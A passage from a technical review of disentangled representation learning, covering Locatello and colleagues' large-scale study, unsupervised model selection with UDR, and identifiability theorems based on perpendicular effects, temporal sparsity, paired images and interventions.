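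For each method and data set, they tried six strengths of the method's penalty and trained 50 models at each strength, differing only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. With six methods and seven data sets, this made 12,600 models. All had the same network architecture and ten latent variables, and trained for 300,000 steps.

The researchers then used the true factors to compute six scores for each model, including MIG, DCI disentanglement and the classifier accuracy that Higgins and colleagues had introduced with beta-VAE. They tried to predict these scores from the settings. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed.

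These averages hide large differences between data sets. Averaging the published percentages over the six scores gives:

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 3DShapes | 20% | 56% | 44% |
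| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |

Without the SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites datasets, the choice of method alone explains only about 26% of the variance in disentanglement scores. No method was consistently better than the others, and a lucky run with a poor regularization strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Training the same program twice on the same images could therefore produce one well-disentangled model and one poor one.

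The exact percentages depend on the study's design. A wider range of strengths would probably have increased the share due to strength, and some of the variation attributed to the seed may be noise in the scores. Locatello and colleagues kept the architecture, the number of latent variables and the optimiser fixed, so they did not test whether other choices would make training more reliable. Their data were mostly synthetic images with a few independent factors, which should be an easy case.

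### Choosing a model without labels

Variation between runs matters more because researchers cannot simply train 50 models and keep the best. All six scores require the true factors, and someone who has those for many images could use them in training. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute among quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, but none was consistently related to the disentanglement scores.

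They also tried to transfer settings from labeled data sets to unlabeled ones. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the method and strength with the highest score for one seed, then compared a model trained with those settings but a different seed to a randomly chosen model. When the data set and score stayed the same, the selected settings did at least as well as the random choice in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 62.6% with a different score, 59.3% with a different data set, and 54.9% when both changed. Guessing would give about 50%. The 80.7% result requires labels on the data set of interest, so it doesn't help someone who has none.

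*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and added a data set of robotic arm images. The success rate when both score and data set changed was now 52.7%. Settings transfer badly between scores partly because different scores can rank the same models differently. Two models trained on 3DShapes looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one latent variable at a time. The first scored higher than the second on MIG (0.66 against 0.33) but lower on DCI disentanglement (0.77 against 0.94).

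Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which chooses models by how closely their representations match. It relies on the assumption that disentangled models are all alike, while entangled models differ from one another. The first half of the assumption comes from Rolínek and colleagues' work on the diagonal posterior. If a VAE favours particular directions in a data set, successful runs should all find the same ones, up to order and sign. Unsuccessful runs may end up at any of many rotations.

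The procedure is:

1. Train several models with each setting, using different seeds.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting.
3. For each pair, measure how similar every latent variable of one model is to every latent variable of the other, ignoring the sign. Check whether each variable has one clear counterpart.
4. Take the median over a model's pairs as its score.

In step 3, Duan and colleagues take the largest similarity in each row and column of the table, square it, divide the square by the sum of that row or column, and average the results. They leave out latent variables that carry almost no information. Suppose two models have two latent variables each, with similarities of 0.9 between counterparts and 0.1 between the others. Each row and column contributes 0.9²/(0.9 + 0.1), so the score is 0.81. If one model is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other, all four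 similarities are about 0.71 and the score falls to about 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, many of which came from Locatello and colleagues' study. Its rankings correlated with those of four label-based scores at 0.54 on average, or 0.60 when they also compared models across settings. The label-based scores correlated with each other at only 0.67 on average, so UDR agreed with them nearly as well as could be expected. Five comparisons per model were enough to produce usable rankings.

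UDR also avoids a weakness of the label-based scores, which count only one set of factors as correct. Colour, for instance, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that learns one description scores low if the labels use the other, but it can still score well on UDR if the other runs learn the same description.

This flexibility is risky because agreement between runs is evidence only of statistical identifiability, so UDR would also give high scores to runs that all stored the same mixture of factors. It can be trusted to find the true factors only where the theory behind it holds, which again requires the model to match the data.

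Duan and colleagues list other limits of UDR. It cannot identify a single good model among many bad ones, because no other model has a similar representation. It often scores models that find only some of the factors higher, because such models tend to separate those factors more cleanly. It also assumes that factors are continuous and requires training many models. Locatello and colleagues accept that UDR may help to choose stable settings, but still call unsupervised model selection an unsolved problem.

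This has changed little in more recent work. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used UDR to choose the sparsity level and learning rate for autoencoders trained on the internal activity of language models, but reports that there seems to be no way to tell good seeds from bad ones without labels. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) also calls the problem open. It selected the beta-VAE and FactorVAE models in its comparison by their MIG, which requires the true factors. The results therefore show what these methods can do when someone with labels picks the settings, and a user without labels should expect less.

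In his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labelling about 0.01% to 0.5% of the images, even imprecisely, was enough to train and identify disentangled models on the seven data sets. In dSprites, 0.01% is about 74 images. This is practical when people already know which factors they want, but it doesn't help them discover factors nobody has thought of.

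### Learning from fewer examples

Many researchers had expected disentangled variables to make later learning easier, since a program that needs an object's size could read it from a single variable. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from each model's latent variables. They divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000. A classifier that reached 60% and then 80% would score 0.75. A higher ratio means the first 100 examples brought the classifier closer to its accuracy after 10,000.

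Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios, with exceptions such as MIG and DCI disentanglement on 3DShapes with one type of classifier. The ratio is also an imperfect measure, because a useless representation can get a high value if the classifier does equally badly with 100 and 10,000 examples, as happened with some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites. Locatello and colleagues add that few of their models were well disentangled, so better ones might have given a different result.

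Results were more favourable on a harder task. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles similar to those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver must choose it from six candidates. In every row, between one and three factors stay constant. For example, all three pictures in a row might show the same shape in different sizes and colours. The solver must use the two complete rows to work out which factors stay constant.

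The researchers trained 360 unsupervised models on the individual pictures, and then trained 3,600 networks to solve the puzzles from the models' latent variables. Early in training, networks with more disentangled inputs were more accurate. The correlation was strong for two of the scores and fairly weak for MIG. It lasted until about 20,000 training steps but had largely disappeared by 100,000, when the original model's reconstruction error was a better predictor of accuracy. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the "few-sample" period covered up to 640,000 puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on 3DShapes with models that had learned from pairs of images, and again found a benefit only at low sample sizes.

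Duan and colleagues found a similar benefit for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent reached a 90% success rate in about 66% fewer steps with the models UDR ranked highest than with those it ranked lowest. These results suggest that disentanglement can speed up learning when a task requires comparing or controlling separate factors. With enough data, a network can learn to use an entangled representation about as well as a disentangled one.

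### Unseen combinations of factors

Another hoped-for benefit is that a model with separate variables for shape and position could handle a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing some images from the training data and asking models to rebuild them afterwards. On dSprites, they compared three kinds of gap:

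- A small one, which removed ellipses only in one corner of the image, and there only at certain sizes and rotations.
- A larger one, which removed all squares from the right half of the image. The models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- A complete one, which removed every shape from the right half.

All the models could fill the small gap but neither of the other two, whatever their degree of disentanglement. When the task was to produce a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. Montero and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model rely on overall similarity to the training images.

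Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors directly. Its average error was lower, but it still failed to draw the missing squares. Perfectly disentangled inputs are therefore not enough, at least for ordinary decoders. They suggest that a model may also need a mechanism for combining the factors while keeping them independent. Such a mechanism did not emerge from a task that required combining factors, in which the model was given two images and had to change one factor of the first to match the second. The model learned highly disentangled variables but failed on the larger gaps in much the same way.

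An encoder could represent a new combination correctly even if the decoder fails to draw it, and the encoder matters more to a person who wants to read the variables. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives some evidence that encoders have the problem too. The paper tested whether classifiers could recognise new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes from the latent variables. Accuracy was often no better than guessing, although every model did well on randomly selected unseen images. Linear classifiers did even worse. A variable that seems to follow size in ordinary tests may therefore be a poor guide to size in a new combination.

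Separating the factors may help more when labels are available. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a model that keeps the computations for predicting different factors separate did better than the others on almost every combination. Some pairs of factors were hard for most of the models, possibly because the factors interact. In dSprites, for example, rotation and shape interact because rotating a heart changes different pixels from rotating a square. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still treats interacting factors as the hard case, in which models can have high disentanglement scores but still fail on new combinations.

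## Recovering factors by restricting how they shape the image

One way around the 2019 theorem is to assume that factors shape the image in a particular way, which excludes the warped generators in its proof. Most theorems of this kind build on the idea that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions, which also helps to explain beta-VAE.

### Independent mechanism analysis

In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) borrowed a principle from research on causality, that the mechanisms that generate data are not tuned to one another. In their example, microphones at a party record several people talking at once. How each voice affects the recordings depends on where the speaker stands, and the guests did not choose their positions to suit each other or the microphones. Gresele and colleagues formalize this principle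 by requiring the columns of the generator's Jacobian to be perpendicular at every point.

They measure violations with the contrast, which is the average over the data of the penalty that Reizinger and colleagues later found in the VAE objective. Geometrically, it is the log volume of a rectangular box with edges as long as the columns, minus the log volume of the slanted box that the columns form. Reordering the latent variables or rescaling each one separately does not change the contrast.

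One argument for the requirement is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In the 12,288-dimensional space of 64-by-64 colour images, the cosine of the angle between them would typically be about 0.01. But the argument assumes that the effects of different factors are like random directions, which is far from obvious for images.

The requirement excludes the warp from the 2019 proof, for example. If the image shows a round ball on a plain background, moving the ball right and moving it up have perpendicular effects of equal size. When the ball is at the centre, a small change in either warped variable moves it diagonally, and the two directions are perpendicular. But at (0.84, 0.50), one change moves the ball right and down and the other moves it right and up, at an angle of 117 degrees. The contrast there is about 0.12, while for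 the true coordinates it is zero everywhere.

Gresele and colleagues proved that warps of this kind raise the contrast above zero if the true generator preserves angles and the warp mixes at least one non-Gaussian factor. They also ruled out the solutions Hyvärinen and Pajunen built from percentiles, when the observed variables are not already independent. They did not prove that these are the only false solutions.

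The researchers generated 1,000 random mixtures of two factors and trained a network to find a percentile solution for each. The contrast was clearly above zero every time. They then trained other networks on mixtures of five and seven factors, with and without a penalty on the contrast, and the penalty brought the learned variables closer to the true ones. The true generators in these tests mostly had exactly perpendicular columns. For random networks that violated the requirement, the false solutions still typically had a higher contrast than the true one.

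### A theorem for perpendicular effects

Earlier proofs of full identifiability covered narrower classes of generator. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) compares several classes, including conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, and the much larger class of functions whose Jacobian columns are perpendicular. Simon and colleagues proved identifiability for this larger class under some additional conditions. They also dropped the requirement that the factors be independent, because distinct concepts can be correlated, as hair length and gender are.

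Perpendicular effects are not enough without independence, as their example of a ball on a field shows. One can describe the ball's position by its distances along and across the field, or by its distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, the two variables move the ball in perpendicular directions.

To choose between them, Simon and colleagues assume that every combination of factor values can occur. Suppose the field is 100 metres long and 60 metres wide. A ball can be at any distance along the field and any distance across it. But its possible distances from the centre depend on its direction, since it can be 55 metres away near a corner but at most 30 metres away straight towards a sideline. The assumption therefore selects the distances along and across the field as the factors. If the ball rolled on a curved stretch of track between two concentric arcs, the assumption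 would select distance and direction from the centre of the arcs. The factors thus depend on where the ball can go, as well as on how its movement changes the image.

This assumption allows factors to be strongly correlated, as long as every combination of their values occurs. For example, one factor can make a particular value of another 90% likely, but it cannot completely determine the other factor.

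The proof needs one more condition, on how factors act jointly. Suppose two generators with perpendicular columns produce the same data. At any point, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) turns the directions of one generator's effects into those of the other. The condition is that if varying each latent variable alone leaves this rotation unchanged, varying them together does too. Simon and colleagues argue that an effect that appears only when factors vary together would belong to the group rather than to any single factor, so the factors would not be separate mechanisms.

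With these assumptions, the argument for correlated factors runs as follows:

1. Take two generators that fit the data and satisfy the assumptions. At every point, the function that converts one set of latent variables into the other stretches the axes, rotates them and stretches them again.
2. Since all combinations occur, each set of latent variables fills a box after rescaling. The conversion maps one box onto the other, with faces going to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
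3. Along an edge, the rotation can therefore only swap or flip axes. It cannot jump from one swap to another, so it stays constant along the edge.
4. Edges in every direction meet at a corner, so at that point the rotation does not change when any single variable varies. By the condition on joint effects, it does not change when several vary together.
5. The generators are analytic, which means that their behaviour around one point determines their behaviour everywhere. The rotation is thus the same swap or flip throughout the box, and the two sets of variables differ only in order and in a separate rescaling of each variable.

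Without the condition on joint effects, the proof would determine the rotation only along the edges of the box. For instance, if the angle of rotation were the product of two latent variables, it would be zero along both edges that meet at (0, 0) but not inside the box. The condition excludes such cases by assumption, and it is hard to say what it means for photographs.

Proposition 2 covers correlated factors and also requires them to have bounded ranges. Proposition 1 covers independent factors, which may have unbounded ranges if the generator behaves regularly at the extremes. As in linear ICA, at most one of these factors may be Gaussian.

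### The test on 720 normalizing flows

Simon and colleagues tested the propositions with normalizing flows, the invertible networks they had also used to replace the VAE's diagonal posterior. They generated data from 3, 6 or 9 independent or correlated factors, using either conformal generators or more general ones with perpendicular columns. For each of the 12 combinations, they trained 30 flows with a penalty on the contrast and 30 without it.

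All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. With it, recovery was often nearly perfect, and about as good for correlated factors as for independent ones. In a comparison with VAEs on six independent factors, the average scores were:

| Score | Flow without penalty | Flow with penalty | VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
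| MCC | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| MIG | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| DCI informativeness | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The informativeness scores show that even the flows without the penalty kept nearly all the information about the factors and merely mixed it up.

The researchers built the data to satisfy their assumptions. They made the general generators from coordinate systems with perpendicular axes, such as polar and elliptic ones. For the correlated factors, they typically drew a quarter of the points evenly from the whole box, so no combination was missing. The experiment therefore tests whether training can find the factors when the assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

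Even on this data, training became less reliable with nine factors. The learned latent space sometimes folded over itself, which fits the data fairly well but violates the assumptions. An extra loss on points near the boundary can help prevent this but requires some knowledge of the data's range. The method is also too computationally demanding for images because it calculates the full Jacobian at every training step. Simon and colleagues describe finding an efficient substitute as an open problem.

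### ICA after training

Nelson and colleagues' method, a plain autoencoder followed by linear ICA, avoids this drawback, but its guarantee needs a stronger assumption. The factors' effects must be perpendicular and also about equally large, so that equal distances between latent values correspond to roughly equal distances between images. A generator that preserves distances exactly, at least over small steps, is called a local isometry.

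*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) shows that if there are as many observed numbers as factors, a local isometry can only rotate, reflect and shift the factors. Assuming a local isometry is more useful for images because they have far more pixels than factors, so the set of possible images can be curved, as a sheet of paper can be rolled up without stretching.

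Nelson and colleagues use a white square on a black background as an example. Moving the square sideways changes pixels only along its left and right edges, and by the same amount wherever the square is, so the generator is an isometry when only position varies. If size also varies, the two effects are still perpendicular, but a step sideways changes more pixels when the square is larger. Making the square four times as wide doubles the distance between the images before and after a small step. The generator is then only nearly isometric, and how close it comes depends on the range of sizes.

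Their theorem on statistical identifiability, the agreement between ideal training runs, limits how far the latent variables of two runs can differ after the best rotation, reflection and shift:

largest difference = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

The decoder may stretch or shrink distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, and c and Δ do not depend on the model. The square root makes the bound grow quickly, with a factor of 0.14 at 1% distortion and 0.46 at 10%.

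Nelson and colleagues measured the agreement in pairs of trained networks. Finding the best rotation requires matched examples from the two networks, but ICA does not. For two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, ICA removed 59% as much mismatch as the best rotation did. For two small language models, it removed 25% as much.

Structural identifiability requires that the real generator also be nearly isometric, that the factors be independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstruct the data perfectly. Near-isometry is difficult to test, so Nelson and colleagues mostly test its consequences.

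One such test used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes the cells, but images also differ between laboratories, microscopes and experiments. For six genes, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish altered cells from unaltered ones and tested them on plates of cells left out of the classifiers' training. They measured accuracy as the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the gene MTOR, the accuracies were:

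- 0.663 with the original latent variables
- 0.690 after whitening, which removes correlations and equalises variances
- 0.705 after whitening and ICA
- 0.679 after whitening and a random rotation.

ICA improved on whitening alone for all six genes, by 0.004 to 0.025, though whitening had contributed more in every case. The random rotation reduced accuracy, so the choice of axes affects how well these classifiers perform. ICA also concentrated the information about the altered genes in fewer variables. This is useful evidence from real data, but it cannot establish that individual variables match the true factors behind the images, because nobody knows what those factors are.

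### Latent quantization

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) builds a preference for separate variables into the architecture. Its autoencoder rounds each latent variable to the nearest of ten values before passing it to the decoder. Each variable has its own ten values, which the network adjusts during training. The method also uses unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that favours simple functions.

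The rounding forces the network to describe many images with combinations of a few values. For example, with two variables and five values each, ten learned numbers define 25 codes. Changing one number changes five codes, so the decoder's task is simplest if that number has the same meaning in all five. Learning 25 unrelated codes would not favor shared meanings in this way.

To measure the result, Hsu and colleagues introduced three scores, of which they consider modularity the most important. For each latent variable, it compares the information about its main factor with the total over all factors. A score of 1 means that every variable is informative about only one factor, and 0 means that every variable is equally informative about all of them. Nelson and colleagues later followed the same protocol. The modularity scores were:

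| Method | 3DShapes | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Autoencoder and ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Quantized autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Nelson and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but their comparison leaves out the quantized autoencoder, which scored higher on average and on three of the four data sets. The two methods were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.84, on the remaining score, which measures how well a linear model can predict the factors. ICA made almost no difference to modularity on MPI3D, the only set of real photographs, which show a robot arm moving objects. Quantization improved modularity there, though less than on 3DShapes.

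Both groups used the true factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case scores.

Both parts of the quantized design contribute. Without the strong weight decay, average modularity fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and with one list of values shared by all variables it fell to 0.68. No theorem supports the method, however, and Hsu and colleagues say they do not understand why it works so well. They also worry that it suits the benchmarks too closely, because the factors in these data sets take a limited number of values, as the model's latent variables do. Some factors have up to 40 values, which the model represented by combining several variables, but continuous factors would be a harder test.

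### A condition that does not need perpendicular effects

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves identifiability for decoders made of linear pieces, such as networks with the common ReLU activation. The latent variables follow a mixture of several Gaussian clusters, and nobody needs to know which cluster an observation came from. Three conditions replace perpendicularity:

- No linear change of the latent variables, with or without a shift, maps the mixture onto itself. Two mirror-image clusters of equal weight would violate this, because reflecting the space swaps them.
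- Each piece of the decoder has a boundary in the data where it alone starts or stops contributing.
- No two combinations of a cluster and a piece produce the same Gaussian in the data.

These conditions determine the decoder and the latent variables up to a single linear change and a shift. The linear change can still mix all the factors, so the representation may not be disentangled. To recover the factors separately, Wu also requires the latent variables to be uncorrelated within each cluster, in both the true and the fitted model.

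For decoders whose pieces need not join up, randomly chosen parameters satisfy the three conditions with probability 1, but parameters that nearly violate them can make the true decoder much harder to identify. In a simple numerical example, the sample needed to distinguish it from a false one grew from 29 to 29,211 observations as the mixture approached symmetry. The theorem also requires as many latent variables as observed numbers, which excludes ordinary images described by a few factors, and Wu offers no training method.

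### Whether these results overturn the 2019 theorem

Simon and colleagues write that their findings challenge the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But they exclude most generators from the start, whereas the 2019 theorem allows all of them. The later theorems are progress because they replace Locatello and colleagues' general call for inductive biases with specific sufficient conditions. They don't show whether the factors people care about satisfy these conditions.

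Simon and colleagues partly avoid this question by making perpendicular effects part of the definition of a meaningful factor, rather than a property to check in each data set. They also point out that a similar penalty has helped image generators separate factors. However, the variables that fit this definition may not be the ones a person would choose.

Lighting and surface colour are a natural pair of factors that breaks the assumption. Suppose a grey object fills half of a picture and a grey wall fills the other half, and each reflects half of the light from a lamp. The brightness of a pixel is the lamp's brightness times the share of light that the surface reflects. Turning up the lamp brightens every pixel, while painting the object a lighter grey brightens only the object's pixels. Because both changes brighten the object's pixels and neither darkens any pixel, the angle between their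 effects is 45 degrees instead of 90. The Isaac3D benchmark includes such pairs, since it varies lighting intensity, object colour and wall colour.

The brightnesses of the object and the wall have perpendicular effects because they change different pixels, but they fail the assumption about combinations. If the lamp's brightness ranges from 1 to 2 and the object reflects between 20% and 80% of the light, the object's brightness can reach 1.6 under the bright lamp but only 0.8 under the dim one. A very bright object therefore never appears next to a dim wall. Neither the two brightnesses nor the original pair of lamp and reflectance satisfies both assumptions, so Proposition 2 does not guarantee that training will find either pair. A penalty on non-perpendicular effects would probably favour the two brightnesses. A person would then need to check the wall's variable as well as the object's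 to tell whether someone had repainted the object or turned up the lamp.

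## Recovering factors from time, paired images and actions

The lamp and the grey object are easier to tell apart in a video. Suppose the lamp flickers while the paint stays the same. A model that stores the brightnesses of the object and the wall has to change both variables at every flicker, while a model that stores the lamp and the object's reflectance changes only one. A single picture contains no such evidence. Researchers have proved that factors can be recovered with side information about time, related images or an agent's actions, even when the generator is almost unrestricted.

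The 2019 proof relies on a warp that mixes the factors without changing their overall distribution. Side information splits the data into parts, and the same warp must then preserve the distribution in every part. For example, two independent Gaussian factors might both have variance 1 in the first minute of a recording, with the variance of the first factor rising to 4 in the second minute. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees leaves their distribution in the first minute unchanged. In the second minute, the rotated variables have a correlation of 0.6, so they are not independent and a learner can reject them.

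### Sources whose statistics change

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method:

1. Cut a recording into numbered segments.
2. Train a network to predict, from a single data point, which segment it came from.
3. Discard the classifying layer and keep the features that feed into it.
4. Apply linear ICA to these features.

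To classify well, the network has to learn how much more probable a data point *x* is in one segment than in another. If the sources *s*ᵢ are independent Gaussians whose variances change between segments, the log of this ratio is a weighted sum with one term per source:

log *p*_τ(*x*) − log *p*₁(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(τ) · *s*ᵢ² + a constant for segment τ

The generator stretches space in the same way in every segment, so this effect cancels out. With ideal training, the features are a linear mixture of the squared sources, which ICA can separate. This requires the sources' variances to change in sufficiently different ways across segments. If two variances always rose and fell together, the weights of those sources would be proportional in every segment, and the network would only have to learn their combined effect.

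Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on nonlinear mixtures of 20 artificial sources. It recovered them reasonably well, while the other methods they tried failed. More segments helped, and more layers in the mixing network made the task harder. They also trained it on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. A simple classifier then used the features to predict whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling something, or nothing. It did better with these features than with those from the other methods. This is evidence that the features are useful, but it can't show that they match the true sources in the brain recordings, which are unknown.

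*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) presents the identifiable VAE, which replaces the fixed prior of a VAE with one that depends on an additional observed variable *u*, such as the segment number, the previous data point or a class label. The factors must be independent given *u*, and *u* must take at least *nk* + 1 values with sufficiently different effects, where *n* is the number of factors and *k* is the number of quantities that control each factor's distribution. For example, five Gaussian factors with changing means and variances would require 11 values.

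On artificial data with five sources and 40 segments, the identifiable VAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed. The identifiable VAE also succeeded on data where the segment could be identified from one observed signal alone. Time-contrastive learning failed on that data because its classifier could predict the segment without separating the sources.

This approach does not solve the important case where only the means of the Gaussian factors change. The round cloud then moves but stays round, so a rotated description fits every segment equally well. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their original claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, after finding an error in the proof.

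### Small steps and occasional jumps in video

These theorems leave open whether ordinary scenes change in ways that help recover the factors. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2020) measured this on more than 300,000 pairs of object outlines from YouTube videos and recordings made by cars. Between frames, an object's position and size usually changed very little but occasionally changed a lot. Such changes are called sparse, and their distribution is far from Gaussian.

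SlowVAE is a VAE trained on pairs of neighbouring frames. Its prior gives each latent variable in the second frame a Laplace distribution centred on its value in the first, so training penalises the sum of the absolute changes. If a ball moves one unit to the right, the correct variables, horizontal and vertical position, change by 1 and 0, for a total of 1. If those variables are rotated by 45 degrees, both change by 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A Gaussian prior would penalise the sum of the squared changes, which is 1 in both cases, so it could not distinguish the two sets of variables.

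Klindt and colleagues proved that the factors are then identifiable up to order and sign. The theorem requires an injective generator (different factor values always give different images), factors that change independently, and a model whose distribution of changes exactly matches the true one. Their measurements showed that the second condition fails, since an object's motion typically changes both its position and its apparent size. They found no clear sign that these dependencies affected disentanglement.

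### Pairs of images that share some factors

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello and colleagues used pairs of images that share at least one factor but need not be neighbouring frames. The model is not told which factors are shared. They proved that knowing how many factors differ is enough to recover the factors, provided the set of shared factors varies sufficiently between pairs. If colour and size always changed together, for example, no pair would show that they are separate.

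Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not even need the number. It handles each pair as follows:

1. Encode both images, which gives a mean and a variance for every latent variable.
2. For each variable, compute the KL divergence between its two distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest divergence, and treat every variable below it as shared.
4. Replace the two distributions of each shared variable with their average.
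5. Rebuild both images and train with the beta-VAE objective.

Suppose a box turns from red to blue while its position and size stay the same, and the encoder has already separated these three factors. With a standard deviation of 0.1 throughout, the divergence is the squared difference between the means divided by 0.02:

| Latent variable | Mean, red box | Mean, blue box | Divergence | Mean after step 4 |
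|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.52 for both |
| Size | −1.20 | −1.18 | 0.02 | −1.19 for both |
| Colour | 0.90 | −0.70 | 128 | unchanged |

The threshold is about 64, so the program averages position and size and leaves colour alone. Both copies come out almost perfectly.

Now suppose the encoder has mixed position and colour by a rotation of 30 degrees. The change of colour moves one mixed variable by 1.39 and the other by 0.80, giving divergences of 96 and 32. The second divergence is below the threshold, which is now about 48, so the program averages that variable as if it were shared. The decoder then draws both boxes with slightly wrong positions and colours, and training can reduce this error by undoing the rotation.

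A 45-degree rotation would incur no penalty on this pair, because both mixed variables would change equally and stay above the threshold. A program given the number of changed factors, here one, would still average one of the two variables. This is why that number matters in the theorem.

Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 trained on single images, using five data sets, and found that pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably. They also recommend using reconstruction error to choose between models trained on pairs. This requires no labels, but it had not been reliable for models trained on single images.

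Klindt and colleagues compared Ada-GVAE and SlowVAE with PCL, the sequence-based method that had withstood Zietlow and colleagues' altered images. They chose SlowVAE's settings with the help of UDR and then used the same ones everywhere. The average MCC over 10 seeds was:

| Data | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, random number of factors changed | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, sparse changes | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
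| Sprites moving like objects in YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.05 seconds apart | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.15 seconds apart | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The score of 0.80 is encouraging because the pedestrians and their movements are real. But the images show only the pedestrians' outlines, with no background, and the score covers only horizontal position, vertical position and size. SlowVAE had no advantage on the sprites with realistic movements. Klindt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because MCC is poorly suited to shape and rotation.

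It is also unclear how much of SlowVAE's success comes from time. A version with a Gaussian expectation did much worse, as the theorem predicts. Yet SlowVAE also did best on the first row of the table, where the changes do not fit its assumptions at all, and unlike PCL it did badly on the altered images. The diagonal posterior it shares with beta-VAE probably accounts for part of its success.

### Interventions and actions

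In the methods so far, the factors are mostly independent, at least once the side information is known. Real factors often influence one another, as when a switch controls a lamp. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the variables and these influences from raw data. Its theorems often rely on interventions, which are changes to the way a variable gets its value. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues showed that pairs of observations from before and after random, unknown interventions can be enough to recover both.

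Many other theorems use separate collections of data, called environments, that differ in which interventions took place. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list what the strongest general results of this type assume:

- Each intervention changes exactly one variable.
- It also cuts that variable off from its usual causes.
- Every variable has a matched pair of interventions.
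- The two interventions in a pair have different effects almost everywhere.
- The samples within an environment are independent of one another.
- The number of variables is known.

An agent that acts on its surroundings produces a messier form of this data. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) gives a VAE the frames before and after each action and a description of the action, such as a robot's movement. The description doesn't include which variables the action affected. *BISCUIT* assumes that each variable has only two ways of changing from one moment to the next, one when the action affects it and one when it doesn't.

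This assumption resolves the case of Gaussian factors with changing means. Suppose one action shifts the expected angle of a door by 1, another shifts the expected brightness of a lamp by 1, and a third does both. Each true variable shifts by either 0 or 1. If the two variables are rotated by 45 degrees, one shifts by 0, 0.71 or 1.41, and the other by −0.71, 0 or 0.71. A yes-or-no switch cannot produce three different shifts, so the rotated variables don't fit the model.

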